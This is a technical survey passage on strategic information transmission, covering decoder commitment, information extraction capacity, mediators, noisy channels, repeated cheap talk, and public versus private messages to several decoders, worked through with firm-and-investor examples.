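A decoding rule announced in advance gives the encoder a menu of actions. In mechanism design, Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) studies a decoder that cannot promise payments, and shows that it need only choose a set of permitted actions from which the encoder picks its favourite. In mismatched source coding, which Amos Lapidoth studied in 1997, the decoder designs a codebook to suit one distortion function, knowing that the encoder will use another to choose entries from it.

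### The long-block solution

In Le Treust and Tomala's solution for long blocks, the decoder chooses how often each message occurs, P(w), and how it will respond, P(v|w). The encoder then chooses the joint distribution of source symbol U and message W that maximises its expected utility. As in long blocks without commitment, the frequencies of U and of W are fixed, and I(U;W) is at most the channel capacity C.

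The decoder picks P(w) and P(v|w) to maximise its own expected utility, assuming that the encoder breaks ties against it. The decoder's action no longer has to be a best response to its belief after each message, as it did when the encoder led. Instead, the encoder's choice of messages must be a best response.

The decoder can impose the message frequencies because it writes the codebook. The codebook has about 2 to the power nC random entries, so it is very unlikely that any of them matches the source block closely enough for their joint frequencies to have mutual information noticeably above C bits per symbol. The encoder can therefore do no better than these limits allow, and ordinary source coding lets it come close.

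Suppose the firm gets a tiny bonus for each funded project that is good. Over a perfect channel, the investor can announce that it will fund exactly half of the projects in a long block, whichever half the firm names. The firm can't change the number of projects funded, so it names the good ones to earn the bonus. The investor's payoff approaches 1/2 per project, compared with 0 when the firm commits first. At noise 1/4, the investor does best with a quota of about one project in six. Nearly every project on the firm's list is then good, and the investor gets about 0.165 per project.

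Without the bonus, the firm is indifferent between lists. If it breaks ties against the investor, it lists bad projects, so the investor does best to fund nothing.

Le Treust and Tomala also state that no code gives the decoder more than their formula, but codes that treat positions differently can again do better. Suppose the investor from the earlier example, who can postpone projects, has a channel that carries half a bit per project. The investor can commit to postponing every even-numbered project and use the whole channel for the others, which yields 1/2 per project in the limit. The formula gives only about 0.35, because it lets the firm move good projects into the postponed group.

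### Exact recovery and the sender graph

Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, consider a decoder that wants to recover as many source blocks as possible without any error. Let the encoder's gain from a lie be φ₁(u,v) − φ₁(u,u), the change in its utility when the source is u and the decoder outputs v instead of u. One of their examples has three symbols and these gains:

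| Source symbol | Decoder outputs 0 | Decoder outputs 1 | Decoder outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the decoder outputs whatever the encoder reports, the encoder reports 0 as 1 and may report 1 as 2, so the decoder is guaranteed to recover only the symbol 2. The decoder does better if it announces that it will never output 1. An encoder that observes 0 must then choose between outputs 0 and 2, so it reports 0. An encoder that observes 2 still reports 2. The decoder therefore recovers both 0 and 2, but never 1.

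The *sender graph* generalises this idea. Its points are the possible source blocks, and a line joins two blocks if the encoder would gain or break even by passing off at least one of them as the other, with the gain averaged over positions. The decoder can't recover both blocks in a joined pair, since the encoder could misreport one of them at no loss. It can recover any set of blocks with no lines between them by announcing that it will output only blocks from that set, because the encoder then loses by misreporting any of them. The maximum number of blocks that the decoder can recover is therefore the size of the largest such set.

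Vora and Kulkarni define the *information extraction capacity* as the limit, for long blocks, of the n-th root of this number. It can be anything from 1 to the number of source symbols, and its base-2 logarithm is the rate in bits per symbol. They give a lower and an upper bound:

- **Lower bound.** Take a set of symbols in which every cycle of lies has a negative total gain, such as reporting 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0. The capacity is at least the size of the largest such set. To reach it, the decoder accepts only blocks that contain each symbol in the set equally often. A lie can then only rearrange symbols, and every rearrangement consists of cycles.
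- **Upper bound.** Join two symbols if the gains from misreporting each as the other add up to zero or more. The capacity is at most the *Shannon capacity* of this graph. Shannon introduced this quantity to measure how many messages a noisy channel can carry with no error at all, with lines joining inputs that the channel can confuse.

With long blocks, the decoder can sometimes extract information at the same rate as if the encoder were honest. Suppose a source has three values, and the encoder gains 1 from any understatement and loses 4 from any overstatement. Every pair of values is joined, so the decoder can recover only one value from a single report. But every cycle of lies includes an overstatement, so the encoder's total gain over a cycle is at most −4 + 1 + 1 = −2. The extraction capacity is therefore 3, the maximum for a source with three values.

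A fixed bias passes the same test. Suppose the source is a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1, and b = 0.05. Overstating the source by d changes the encoder's utility by 0.1d − d², so the encoder gains from overstatements smaller than 0.1 and breaks even at 0.1. The decoder can therefore recover at most ten values from single reports, spaced 0.11 apart. Around a cycle, the overstatements and understatements cancel, leaving only the negative squared terms. The capacity with long blocks is therefore 101, the full number of source values.

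Under its original utility, the firm gains 1 when a bad project passes as good and loses 1 when a good one passes as bad, so the sum is zero and the capacity is only 1. Adding the tiny bonus for good projects makes the sum negative and raises the capacity to 2. As with the investor's quota, a very slight preference for the truth is enough if the decoder can handle many projects together.

### Five symbols in a circle

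Suppose the source is one of five directions, numbered 0 to 4 around a circle. The encoder loses nothing if the decoder outputs a neighbouring direction, but loses 1 if the output is further away. From a single report, the decoder can recover at most two directions, such as 0 and 2. If it applies a rule that does this to each of two reports, it recovers four pairs of directions.

A rule designed for pairs recovers five of them: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these differ by two steps around the circle in at least one position, so the encoder loses by reporting one as another. That is √5 ≈ 2.24 directions per symbol, or 1.16 bits instead of 1. Lovász proved in 1979 that the Shannon capacity of the five-cycle is √5, so longer blocks do no better. Vora and Kulkarni prove that the extraction capacity equals the Shannon capacity for any graph when gains of 0 and −1 are arranged in this way.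 The extraction capacity is therefore hard to compute in general, and it remains unknown even for some small graphs.

They also prove that, over a noisy channel, the decoder recovers blocks at a rate equal to the smaller of the encoder's extraction capacity and the channel's zero-error capacity. Suppose the five directions pass through a channel with five inputs, and noise can confuse each input only with its two neighbours. Five pairs of inputs can then always be told apart, and the decoder can assign one to each of the five pairs of directions, so the rate is still √5.

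Exact recovery is a strict standard, however. A binary symmetric channel with noise 0.05 can turn either input into either output, so the decoder can't recover anything with certainty, even from an honest encoder. The channel's zero-error capacity is therefore 1, measured, like the extraction capacity, as the number of messages per use.

### Allowing rare errors

A decoder that tolerates rare errors can use ordinary codes, but it must still avoid accepting too many blocks. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) studies this case over a perfect channel. For a binary source, the error probability can tend to 0 if and only if the encoder's gains from the two possible lies add up to less than zero. Otherwise it tends to 1 whatever rule the decoder announces.

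Even when the sum is negative, the decoder may have to leave capacity unused. Suppose a sensor reports faults, which occur 10% of the time. It gains 1 when the decoder records a false fault and loses 2 when the decoder misses a real one. The decoder can succeed by accepting only blocks in which about 10% of the symbols are faults. This takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per symbol, the entropy of the source.

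If the decoder accepts so many blocks that its rate exceeds H(0.2) = 0.722 bits, its error probability tends to 1, although the channel can carry a full bit. At that rate it must accept some blocks with more than 20% faults. A sensor with a typical source block could then deny all its real faults, losing 2 × 0.1 in payoff, and gain more than that by reporting false ones.

These results allow a vanishing share of wrong symbols in each block. Vora and Kulkarni prove that the probability of at least one wrong symbol doesn't vanish if some lie leaves the encoder at least as well off as the truth. The number of faults in a block varies by chance, and the decoder corrects that number to one it accepts.

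### Delegation with a fixed bias

When the decoder handles only one source value, it cannot use a quota, but it can still choose which actions to permit. With a uniform source and quadratic costs, if the decoder permits every action, the encoder always chooses U + b and the decoder's cost is b² = 0.0025. The decoder can reduce this cost by capping the actions, because the encoder's choices are too high and the highest of them exceed 1, the largest possible source value.

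Under the general condition in *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best cap must equal the average source value in the cases where the encoder wants to exceed it. The encoder wants to exceed a cap c when U is above c − b. For a uniform source, the average of U in those cases is (1 + c − b)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. With b = 0.05, the encoder may choose any action up to 0.95.

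Both costs follow from the two ranges of the source:

- When U is below 1 − 2b, the encoder chooses U + b. Its own cost is zero and the decoder's is b².
- When U is above 1 − 2b, the action is 1 − b, the midpoint of the remaining range. This range has length 2b and contributes 2b³/3 to the decoder's expected cost and 8b³/3 to the encoder's.

The decoder's expected cost is (1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0023. The encoder's is 8b³/3, or about 0.0003.

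The decoder must keep to its rule even when it would gain by breaking it. If the encoder chooses 0.45, the decoder knows that the source is exactly 0.40 and would do better by acting at 0.40. If the encoder expected the decoder to do that, it would exaggerate, and the players would be back in the game without commitment.

Removing actions from the middle of the permitted range doesn't help the decoder. If it forbids an interval of width w, an encoder whose favourite action lies inside chooses the nearer endpoint. These shifts average to zero, but their spread adds w³/12 to the decoder's expected cost.

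Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that lotteries don't help in this example either. Suppose the decoder lowers its average action by a small amount δ whenever the source is below some value t. To stop the encoder from choosing higher actions instead, the decoder must make those actions riskier, and this extra variance affects almost every source value. The decoder gains less than 2bδt from the lower actions but loses at least δt from the variance. At b = 0.05, the gain is less than a tenth of the loss. When b is 1/2 or more, the decoder does best to ignore the encoder and always choose 1/2.

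The decoder's best rule changes if the encoder must spend effort to learn the source, as in Ball and Gao's model. An encoder with b = 0.05 that learns nothing would choose 0.55, so forbidding actions around 0.55 gives it a reason to learn more. For some levels of required effort, the decoder even prefers a slightly biased encoder to an unbiased one. For a decoder without a prior, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives an optimal rule that draws the permitted set at random. In some cases, every such set contains a default action and excludes an interval just above it.

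Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that delegation problems and encoder-first problems can be translated into each other by swapping the roles of source values and actions. In the encoder-first problems they cover, the code divides the source range into intervals and single points. The translation changes the utility functions, and with the same utilities the two kinds of problem can have different outcomes. For example, a decoder that learns only whether a uniform source is above 1/3 acts at 1/6 or 2/3. If an unbiased encoder may choose between those two actions, it switches at 5/12, halfway between them, rather than at 1/3.

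With many source values, the decoder can do better than the cap by using a quota. For example, it can commit to using each of the actions 1/101, 2/101, …, 100/101 once in every block of 100, and ask the encoder to rank the source values. As in long blocks without commitment, fixing the actions removes the effect of the bias, so the encoder ranks honestly. The decoder's mean squared error is 1/606, about 0.0017, and falls towards zero as blocks get longer, while the encoder's approaches b². The decoder doesn't need to commit here, because k/101 is already its best estimate of the k-th lowest value.

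### Who gains from commitment

With one source value at a time and b = 0.05, the three orders of commitment give these costs:

| Who commits | Rule or code | Decoder's cost | Encoder's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder | Report the exact value | 0 | 0.0025 |
| The decoder | Permit any action up to 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |
| Neither | Best equilibrium, with three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

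Each player does best when the other commits. If the encoder commits, it reveals the source exactly, and the decoder takes the action it prefers. If the decoder commits, the encoder gets the action that the encoder prefers, except near the top of the range. In both cases, the decoder's action follows the source closely, and the player that committed bears nearly all the loss from the bias.

Each player would still rather commit than have nobody commit. Without commitment, the encoder can't be trusted to report exactly and the decoder can't be trusted to leave the choice to the encoder, so the message names only one of three wide intervals. The resulting uncertainty adds 0.0159 to each player's loss, more than six times the 0.0025 that the bias adds for a player who bears it in full. The bias adds to the encoder's loss as well.

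With one project at a time, the investor gains nothing by committing first, because the firm would always send whichever signal is most likely to get the project funded. The investor gets 0 in all three cases, so it has no preference among them. The firm gets 4/7 if it commits first and 0 otherwise, so it prefers to commit first.

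## Partial commitment, mediators and repeated exchange

The firm gets 4/7 if it can bind itself to its best code and 0 if it reports on one project with no commitment. Most devices can commit only partially. A manufacturer can publish a device's firmware, a standards body can certify it, an auditor can check the device's reports, and a bad record can lose the device future business. But the owner may be able to replace the firmware, the auditor may see only totals, and a device about to be switched off has no future business to lose.

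### A code that the firm follows only some of the time

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study encoders whose utility depends only on the decoder's action. Without commitment, such an encoder sends whichever message gives it the highest payoff, so all the messages it uses must give it the same payoff. A committed encoder can join any two points on the graph of f with a straight line, but one without commitment can join only points at the same height. Its best equilibrium payoff is the value, at the prior, of the smallest quasiconcave function that is nowhere below f. With two source symbols, a quasiconcave function never rises again once it has fallen. The firm's f never falls, so it is already quasiconcave, and the firm's best payoff at a prior of one half is f's value there, which is 0.

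Other encoders of this kind can do better than silence. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, one of two reforms is good, with equal probability, and a lawmaker adopts a reform only if at least 3/4 sure that it is good. A think tank gets 1 if the lawmaker adopts the first reform, 2 for the second and 0 for neither. In its best equilibrium, the think tank always recommends the second reform when that one is good, and a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker is then indifferent after that recommendation and follows it half the time, so either recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0 from silence and 5/3 under commitment.

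*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers an encoder that is only partly committed. The encoder announces a code, which determines the message with probability q. Otherwise, the encoder sees the source and sends whatever it likes. The decoder can't tell which happened.

Suppose the firm announces a code that labels every good project "good" and a share h of the bad ones. When it is free to choose, it labels everything "good". A bad project therefore gets the label "good" with probability 1 − q + qh, and the investor funds projects with that label only if

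1 − q + qh ≤ 1/7.

If q is at least 6/7, the firm can set h = (q − 6/7)/q, which makes the two sides equal. The investor then faces the same mixture of projects as under full commitment, and the firm gets 4/7. The announced code mislabels 9.8% of bad projects at q = 0.95 and none at q = 6/7, compared with 14.3% under full commitment.

Below 6/7, even an honest code is not enough, because the firm mislabels more than one bad project in seven when it is free to choose. The investor's belief after "good" is at most 1/(2 − q), which is less than 7/8, so it funds nothing and the firm gets 0. The payoff drops suddenly because the firm has no more honesty to add to its announced code, and the investor has no intermediate response between funding and refusing. With a loss of L on bad projects instead of 7, the threshold is 1 − 1/L, so a larger possible loss requires a more reliable code. (An investor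 that breaks ties against the firm needs q to be strictly above the threshold.)

These payoffs assume the players settle on the firm's favourite equilibrium. For any q below 1, the same code also has an equilibrium in which the investor funds nothing. The firm then gains nothing by lying, but when it is free to choose the label, it may still label only bad projects "good", which justifies the investor's refusal. If q is above 7/8, the firm can rule out this equilibrium with a slightly more honest code, which guarantees it a payoff arbitrarily close to (1 + q/7)/2. At q = 0.95, that is 0.568 instead of 0.571.

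The base station needs much less commitment. Its best signal sends "use the first band" 56% of the time under set B, so it keeps its full payoff of 0.744 even if it can choose its message freely up to 56% of the time (q ≥ 0.44). Just below q = 0.44, it can still get the transmitter to choose v = 0.75, and its payoff falls only to 0.727. It loses all influence only when q is below about 0.02.

Weaker commitment can even help the decoder. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a company to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy. When q is 3/4 or more, the leader's best signal leaves the company no better off than silence. At q = 2/3, the leader must commission a fully honest report to keep good news credible, and the company's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Below 2/3, the leader can do no better than silence. The investor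 never gains in this way, because the firm's best code already leads the investor to refuse only bad projects.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops are common at intermediate values of q but rare at q = 1. The full-commitment payoff is fragile only if the decoder must rule out some source symbol completely before taking the encoder's favourite action. They also report Daehong Min's result that, for the uniform source with quadratic costs, any positive probability of commitment helps both players.

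### Evidence and statistical checks

A device might be free to choose what it reports but unable to forge a measurement, for example because its sensor signs each reading. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models an encoder that privately runs tests and then decides which results to disclose. The decoder doesn't know how many tests the encoder could run, so it can't be sure it has seen every result. The paper shows that, under general conditions, the encoder still gets its full-commitment payoff.

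The encoder must have no reason to keep testing after an unfavourable result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that an encoder that always prefers higher actions can count on its commitment payoff, whatever the decoder believes about its ability to run tests, if and only if it would never gain by disclosing more after any result of its best test. The firm meets this condition because a failed project is certainly bad, so more tests can't rescue it, and the investor already funds every project that passes. The leader in the central bank example doesn't meet it, because bad news leaves the company thinking that the economy is good with probability 1/4, and a further test might raise that.

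An auditor may be able to count messages but not check each one. Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies an encoder that is committed only to how often it sends each message. This commitment is enough for the firm, because it gains nothing by moving labels between projects.

Counting messages doesn't stop the base station from misreporting. Moving the transmitter from v = 0 to v = 1 raises the base station's utility by 0.250 under set B but by only 0.135 under set A. If the base station may send "use the first band" only a fixed number of times, it prefers to send it under set B, when the transmitter least wants to follow it, and an auditor who only counts messages wouldn't notice. The same applies to any code that affects the transmitter's choice, so with this kind of audit alone the base station gets 0.676, the same as if it sent nothing.

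In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed the idea of linking many decisions to limit lying. Each player must submit reports whose frequencies match the known distribution of its private information. Chance variation makes some false reports unavoidable, but their share approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. If the firm has to label exactly half of its projects "good", it must mislabel about 4 in 100 on average, or 40 in 10,000. Their general result assumes that each player's utility depends only on its own private information. In the games here, the decoder's utility depends on what the encoder knows, so the encoder can sometimes benefit at the decoder's expense by rearranging its reports, as in the base station example.

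### A mediator that adds noise

A neutral third party, called a *mediator*, can improve cheap talk even though the decoder is free to ignore its advice. The encoder reports privately to the mediator, which recommends an action to the decoder according to a rule that both players know.

For the uniform source with bias b, Goltsman and colleagues find the best result any mediator can achieve. Let D be the decoder's expected cost and L₀ the encoder's expected loss when the source is 0.

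1. The encoder must be willing to report truthfully. If a report of u leads to an average action v̄(u), its expected loss must therefore change with u at the rate −2[v̄(u) − u − b].
2. Averaging the resulting losses over all source values gives an expected loss of L₀ − 2∫(1 − u)[v̄(u) − u − b]du, with the integral taken from 0 to 1.
3. The decoder must be willing to follow the recommendation V, so V must be the posterior mean. This gives E[V] = 1/2 and E[UV] = E[V²], and the variance of V is then 1/12 − D. The expression in step 2 becomes L₀ + b − 2D.
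4. The encoder's expected loss is also D + b², as in any equilibrium with a fixed bias. Setting the two equal gives

D = [b(1 − b) + L₀] / 3.

Since L₀ can't be negative, D is at least b(1 − b)/3. The formula also covers ordinary cheap talk. In the three-interval equilibrium at b = 0.05, the lowest action is 0.067, but the encoder prefers 0.05 at source 0, so L₀ = 0.00028 and D = 0.01593. A mediator can lower D to 0.01583 by making the action at source 0 exactly 0.05.

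The best mediator for b = 0.05 uses four intervals, with boundaries at 0.014, 0.143 and 0.471. It usually recommends 0.05, 0.079, 0.307 or 0.736, depending on the interval. With probability 1/736, it ignores the report and recommends 0.05. Without these random recommendations, the decoder would respond to a recommendation for the lowest interval with an action of only 0.007, and an encoder near the top of that interval would overstate the source. Because of them, a recommendation of 0.05 sometimes comes from a high source value, which raises the decoder's best estimate to 0.05.

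The mediator has to randomise to be of any use, because the encoder could do any fixed filtering itself. The benefit is largest at intermediate biases:

| Bias | Decoder's cost, one message | With a mediator | If the decoder commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

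When the bias b is 0.25, a single message conveys nothing, but a mediator lowers the decoder's loss by a quarter. When b is 1/8, 1/18 or any other value of 1/(2N²) with N a whole number above 1, ordinary cheap talk already reaches the bound.

A mediator does not help the firm. The firm would always submit whichever report gave the better chance of funding, so good and bad projects would have to get the same chance. Half of the recommended projects would then be bad, and the investor would refuse them all. Corrao (2024) proves more generally that when the encoder's utility doesn't depend on the source, a mediator can achieve the commitment payoff only if cheap talk already does.

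### Why a noisy channel can help

A noisy channel can replace the mediator. In *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), the channel replaces the encoder's message with a random one with a small probability, and the decoder can't tell when this happens. In the paper's best equilibria, the encoder uses almost all the messages for the lowest interval and one message for each of the others, so a random message almost certainly looks like a report of the lowest interval. With an error probability of 1/736, this matches the best mediator at b = 0.05.

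In their example, b = 0.1 and the error probability is 1/126. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals, with a boundary at 0.3. Noise allows an equilibrium with three intervals, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. If every message arrived intact, the third interval would reduce the decoder's mean squared error from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Lost messages raise it to 0.0285, and the decoder's inability to recognise them raises it further to 0.0300, which is still below the 0.0308 without noise.

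Blume and colleagues show that a small enough amount of noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2, and that any amount helps when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If it doesn't arrive, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty makes communication possible in a game where reliable messages would fail.

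Adding noise to a perfect channel never helps an encoder that can commit, since it could add the noise itself, which an encoder without commitment can't do. At b = 0.05 and a source value of 0.9, for example, the encoder would like an action of 0.95. The best mediator usually recommends 0.736 at that value and sometimes 0.05, but the encoder would never voluntarily send the message that leads to 0.05. The noise benefits the encoder by making low reports more believable, but only because the encoder can't switch it off when the source is high.

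### Several rounds of talk

The two players can also create the necessary randomness themselves by talking for longer. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterises what conversations can achieve in two-player games where one side is better informed, and shows that long ones can achieve more than a single message. In these conversations, the encoder's disclosures alternate with *jointly controlled lotteries*, random draws that neither player can influence.

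Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found a two-round conversation for the uniform source, which Goltsman and colleagues show to be as good as the best mediator when b is at most 1/8. With b = 0.05, it works like this:

1. The encoder says whether the source is above or below 0.4. At the same moment, each player names a number from 0 to 7. They add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 8.
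2. If the source is below 0.4, the encoder says whether it is above or below 0.1, and the decoder acts at 0.05 or 0.25.
3. If the source is above 0.4 and the remainder is 4 or less, which has probability 5/8, the conversation stops and the decoder acts at 0.7.
4. If the source is above 0.4 and the remainder is 5 or more, the encoder says whether it is above or below 0.6, and the decoder acts at 0.5 or 0.8.

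The lottery discourages exaggeration. An encoder with a source value of 0.39 wants an action of 0.44, so it prefers 0.5 to 0.25. But if it claims a value above 0.4, it will probably get 0.7. At a source value of exactly 0.4, the risk and the possible gain balance. The players must draw the lottery while the encoder is making its claim, since an encoder that knew the result in advance would exaggerate whenever the conversation would continue.

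The decoder's expected loss is 0.01583, the same as with a mediator. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, Goltsman and colleagues prove that no conversation with a fixed maximum length does as well as a mediator. It was an open question whether a conversation of unlimited length could. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation, limited or unlimited, so longer talk doesn't get the firm's single project funded either.

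### Playing again with a new source

*Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2017) studies an encoder with a fixed bias that sends a message at each of N stages. The encoder sees each source value only when that value's stage begins. If it can commit, it reveals every value exactly. If it can't, at the last stage it again reports only which interval the value lies in, because there are no later stages to influence.

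At earlier stages, a message can also affect which equilibrium the players use later. For example, the players could follow a high report with a less informative equilibrium to discourage exaggeration. Sarıtaş and colleagues nevertheless prove that every stage has finitely many intervals if the source values are independent and the one-stage game has finitely many equilibria, as it does for a uniform source. Actions induced by messages with the same future consequences must still be more than 2|b| apart.

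The formula for D shows how little such threats can achieve. Let G be the extra future cost that follows a message, measured from the lowest possible future cost, and let G₀ be its expected value when the source is 0. Both players bear this cost. The same derivation gives

D + E[G] = [b(1 − b) + L₀ + G₀ + 2E[G]] / 3,

so the total is still at least b(1 − b)/3. With independent uniform values and a decoder that always acts on its best estimate, repetition therefore can't lower the average cost per stage below the mediator's. An encoder that sees the whole block in advance can do far better, as the ranking of a hundred source values showed, because it can trade one report off against another.

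The result changes if the source stays the same from one stage to the next. Sarıtaş and colleagues cite an example by Mikhail Golosov and others in which the encoder eventually reveals a constant source exactly if the bias is small. Early messages narrow the source down to a few widely spaced values. If only 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 remain, an encoder with b = 0.05 has no reason to name the wrong one. It is harder to arrange the earlier stages so that the encoder is willing to name the right group.

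Using power to signal is also more worthwhile when the source value persists over several stages. In the earlier Gaussian example with source variance 1 and noise variance 0.5, a committed encoder with a fixed bias signals only if the penalty per unit of power is below 2. If the same value matters for three stages, one signal improves three estimates, and the threshold rises to 6.

### Reputation

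Reputation relies on the decoder learning afterwards whether a report was true. Suppose the firm has one project per period, each with a new investor, and everyone sees how funded projects turn out. Investors trust the firm until a project it labelled "good" turns out to be bad, and then never fund it again. A lie gets the firm 1 now but lowers its payoff by an average of 1/2 in every later period. If the firm values each period's payoff at δ times the previous one's, it stays honest when δ/[2(1 − δ)] is at least 1, that is, when δ is at least 2/3.

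The firm then gets 1/2 per project instead of 4/7, but the investors get 1/2 instead of 0. To get 4/7, the firm would have to mislabel bad projects at random at a rate of exactly one in seven, and investors who see one bad project labelled "good" can't tell whether the firm is keeping to that rate. Lipnowski and Ravid cite James Best and Daniel Quigley's general result that a long-lived encoder facing a series of short-lived decoders can credibly reveal only which group of a fixed partition the source belongs to, with no randomisation within groups. A suitable mediator can restore the commitment payoff if the encoder is patient enough.

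If the same investor stays in the game, the threat to stop funding forever may not be credible, because after a lie both players would gain by agreeing to start again with honest reports. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated games in which threats must remain credible even though players can make such agreements. It assumes that each player can observe the other's full strategy after every period. This is a strong assumption for devices, since an investor that could inspect the firm's labelling rule would not have to infer dishonesty from a single bad project.

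## Several encoders or several decoders

An encoder's signal often reaches more than one decoder. With two decoders, the encoder must decide what to tell both and what to tell each one alone. A decoder can also often compare signals from several encoders. If there are two, it can use one encoder's report to limit what the other gains by lying.

### Public and private messages

Suppose the firm also deals with a rescue fund, which backs a project only if it is at least 7/8 sure the project is *bad*. The firm gets 1 for each project the investor backs and 1 for each project the fund backs, and it can commit to a code. With private messages, it uses its usual code for the investor and the same code with good and bad swapped for the fund. Each then backs 4/7 of the projects, so the firm gets 8/7, or about 1.143, per project. If both see the same message, they hold the same belief, so they never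 both back the same project and the firm gets at most 1 per project.

A committed encoder never needs a public link if its private links have enough capacity, because it can send the same message to each decoder separately. But a public link can save bits. For example, two identical investors can share one public message of 0.69 bits per project, while two private copies would take 1.38 bits.

Without commitment, a public message can make the encoder more believable. Suppose the firm's landlord raises the rent after concluding that a project is probably good. The increase costs the firm 1/2 if the project is good and 2 if it is bad. If the firm sent private messages, it would tell the investor that every project is good and the landlord that every project is bad, so neither would believe it. If the message is public, calling a bad project good gains the firm 1 from the investor but loses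 it 2 in rent, so the firm reports honestly. On average, the firm then gets 1/4 per project and the investor gets 1/2, whereas both would get 0 with private messages.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested cheap talk with one and two receivers in a laboratory. Adding a second receiver changed how senders and receivers behaved, as the theory predicts, and the remaining deviations from the theory tended to disappear as players gained experience.

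### The Gray–Wyner game

Bou Rouphael and Le Treust (2022), in *Strategic Communication with Cost-Dependent Decoders via the Gray-Wyner Network*, combine public and private messages. The encoder commits to a code for blocks of n source symbols, then sends a public message at R₀ bits per symbol and private messages to the two decoders at R₁ and R₂ bits per symbol. All links are noiseless.

Each decoder's cost may depend on the other's action as well as on the source. A decoder therefore needs a belief about what the other has been told, and the announced code determines that belief. The decoders play a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, in which each one's strategy is a best response to the other's, given the messages it has seen. If there are several equilibria, Bou Rouphael and Le Treust assume the one that is worst for the encoder. For example, if two investors each lose money by funding a project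 alone, it is always an equilibrium for both to refuse everything, so under this assumption the firm gets 0 whatever it discloses.

Let W₀ be the public message about one source symbol, and W₁ and W₂ the private ones. The constraints are

- R₀ ≥ I(U;W₀),
- R₀ + R₁ ≥ I(U;W₀,W₁),
- R₀ + R₂ ≥ I(U;W₀,W₂).

The first condition requires the public information to fit on the public link. The other two require everything a decoder learns to fit on the two links it receives.

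The theorem places the encoder's best long-block cost between two bounds. The lower bound is the best cost over all joint distributions of messages that satisfy the constraints. The upper bound is the best cost over those that also make W₁ and W₂ independent given U and W₀, because the random code in the proof picks the two private messages separately. As in the capacity theorem for one decoder, the proof shows that long blocks bring the decoders' beliefs close to their targets, but here each decoder has beliefs about the other decoder's message as well as the source.

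Bou Rouphael and Le Treust state that the bounds meet whenever the encoder's cost is a sum of one term for each decoder. This is true if neither decoder cares about the other's action, but can fail if one does. Suppose there is no public link, and a second investor gains 1 by joining a project that the first investor funds and loses 7 by joining one that the first refuses. The firm gets 1 from each investor that backs a project. It can tell the second investor to join whenever it tells the first to fund, and in enough other cases that the second investor, when told to join, is exactly 7/8 sure that the first is funding. The second investor then joins 65.3% of projects, and the firm gets 1.224 per project. If the two private messages must be independent given the project's quality, the second investor joins only 58.5%, and the firm gets 1.157.

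The constraints also let private information travel over the public link, without necessarily revealing it to the other decoders. The firm could announce publicly whether each project is of the same quality as the one before, and tell only the investor the quality of the first. The investor can then work out every project's quality, while the rescue fund's belief about each one stays at one half. A single private bit is enough for a block of any length. With no private links, however, the formula still gives the firm 8/7 from the investor and the rescue fund, although no code can get it more than 1. The published proof covers only the case in which each private link can carry all the private information meant for its decoder.

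### When one decoder sees everything the other sees

In *successive refinement*, one message goes to both decoders and a second message goes only to the first decoder. Bou Rouphael and Le Treust (2021), in *Strategic Successive Refinement Coding for Bayesian Persuasion with Two Decoders*, solve this problem for an encoder that commits. Each decoder's cost depends only on the source and its own action, so the decoders don't play a game with each other. With W₂ as the shared message, the rates must satisfy R₂ ≥ I(U;W₂) and R₁ + R₂ ≥ I(U;W₁,W₂). The encoder's best cost approaches the optimum under these constraints as blocks get longer, with the same exception when the private link has no capacity.

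The firm's example shows what the encoder loses when one decoder can read the other's message. Suppose the links have ample capacity and the investor sees everything the rescue fund is told. Let q be the fund's belief that a project is good. The investor starts from q, and the firm can split that belief further, which gets the project funded with probability 8q/7, up to a maximum of 1. The fund supports the project if q is at most 1/8. The firm's payoff is therefore 1 + 8q/7 for q up to 1/8, 8q/7 for q above 1/8 and up to 7/8, and 1 for larger q.

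The concave closure of this function at the prior of one half uses the beliefs 1/8 and 1, with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7. The fund gets the same code as it would in private. The investor funds all projects that the shared message reveals to be good and a seventh of the others.

| What the decoders see | Funded by investor | Supported by rescue fund | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same message | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
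| The investor also sees the fund's message | 0.510 | 0.571 | 1.082 |
| Separate private messages | 0.571 | 0.571 | 1.143 |

### Two encoders and one number

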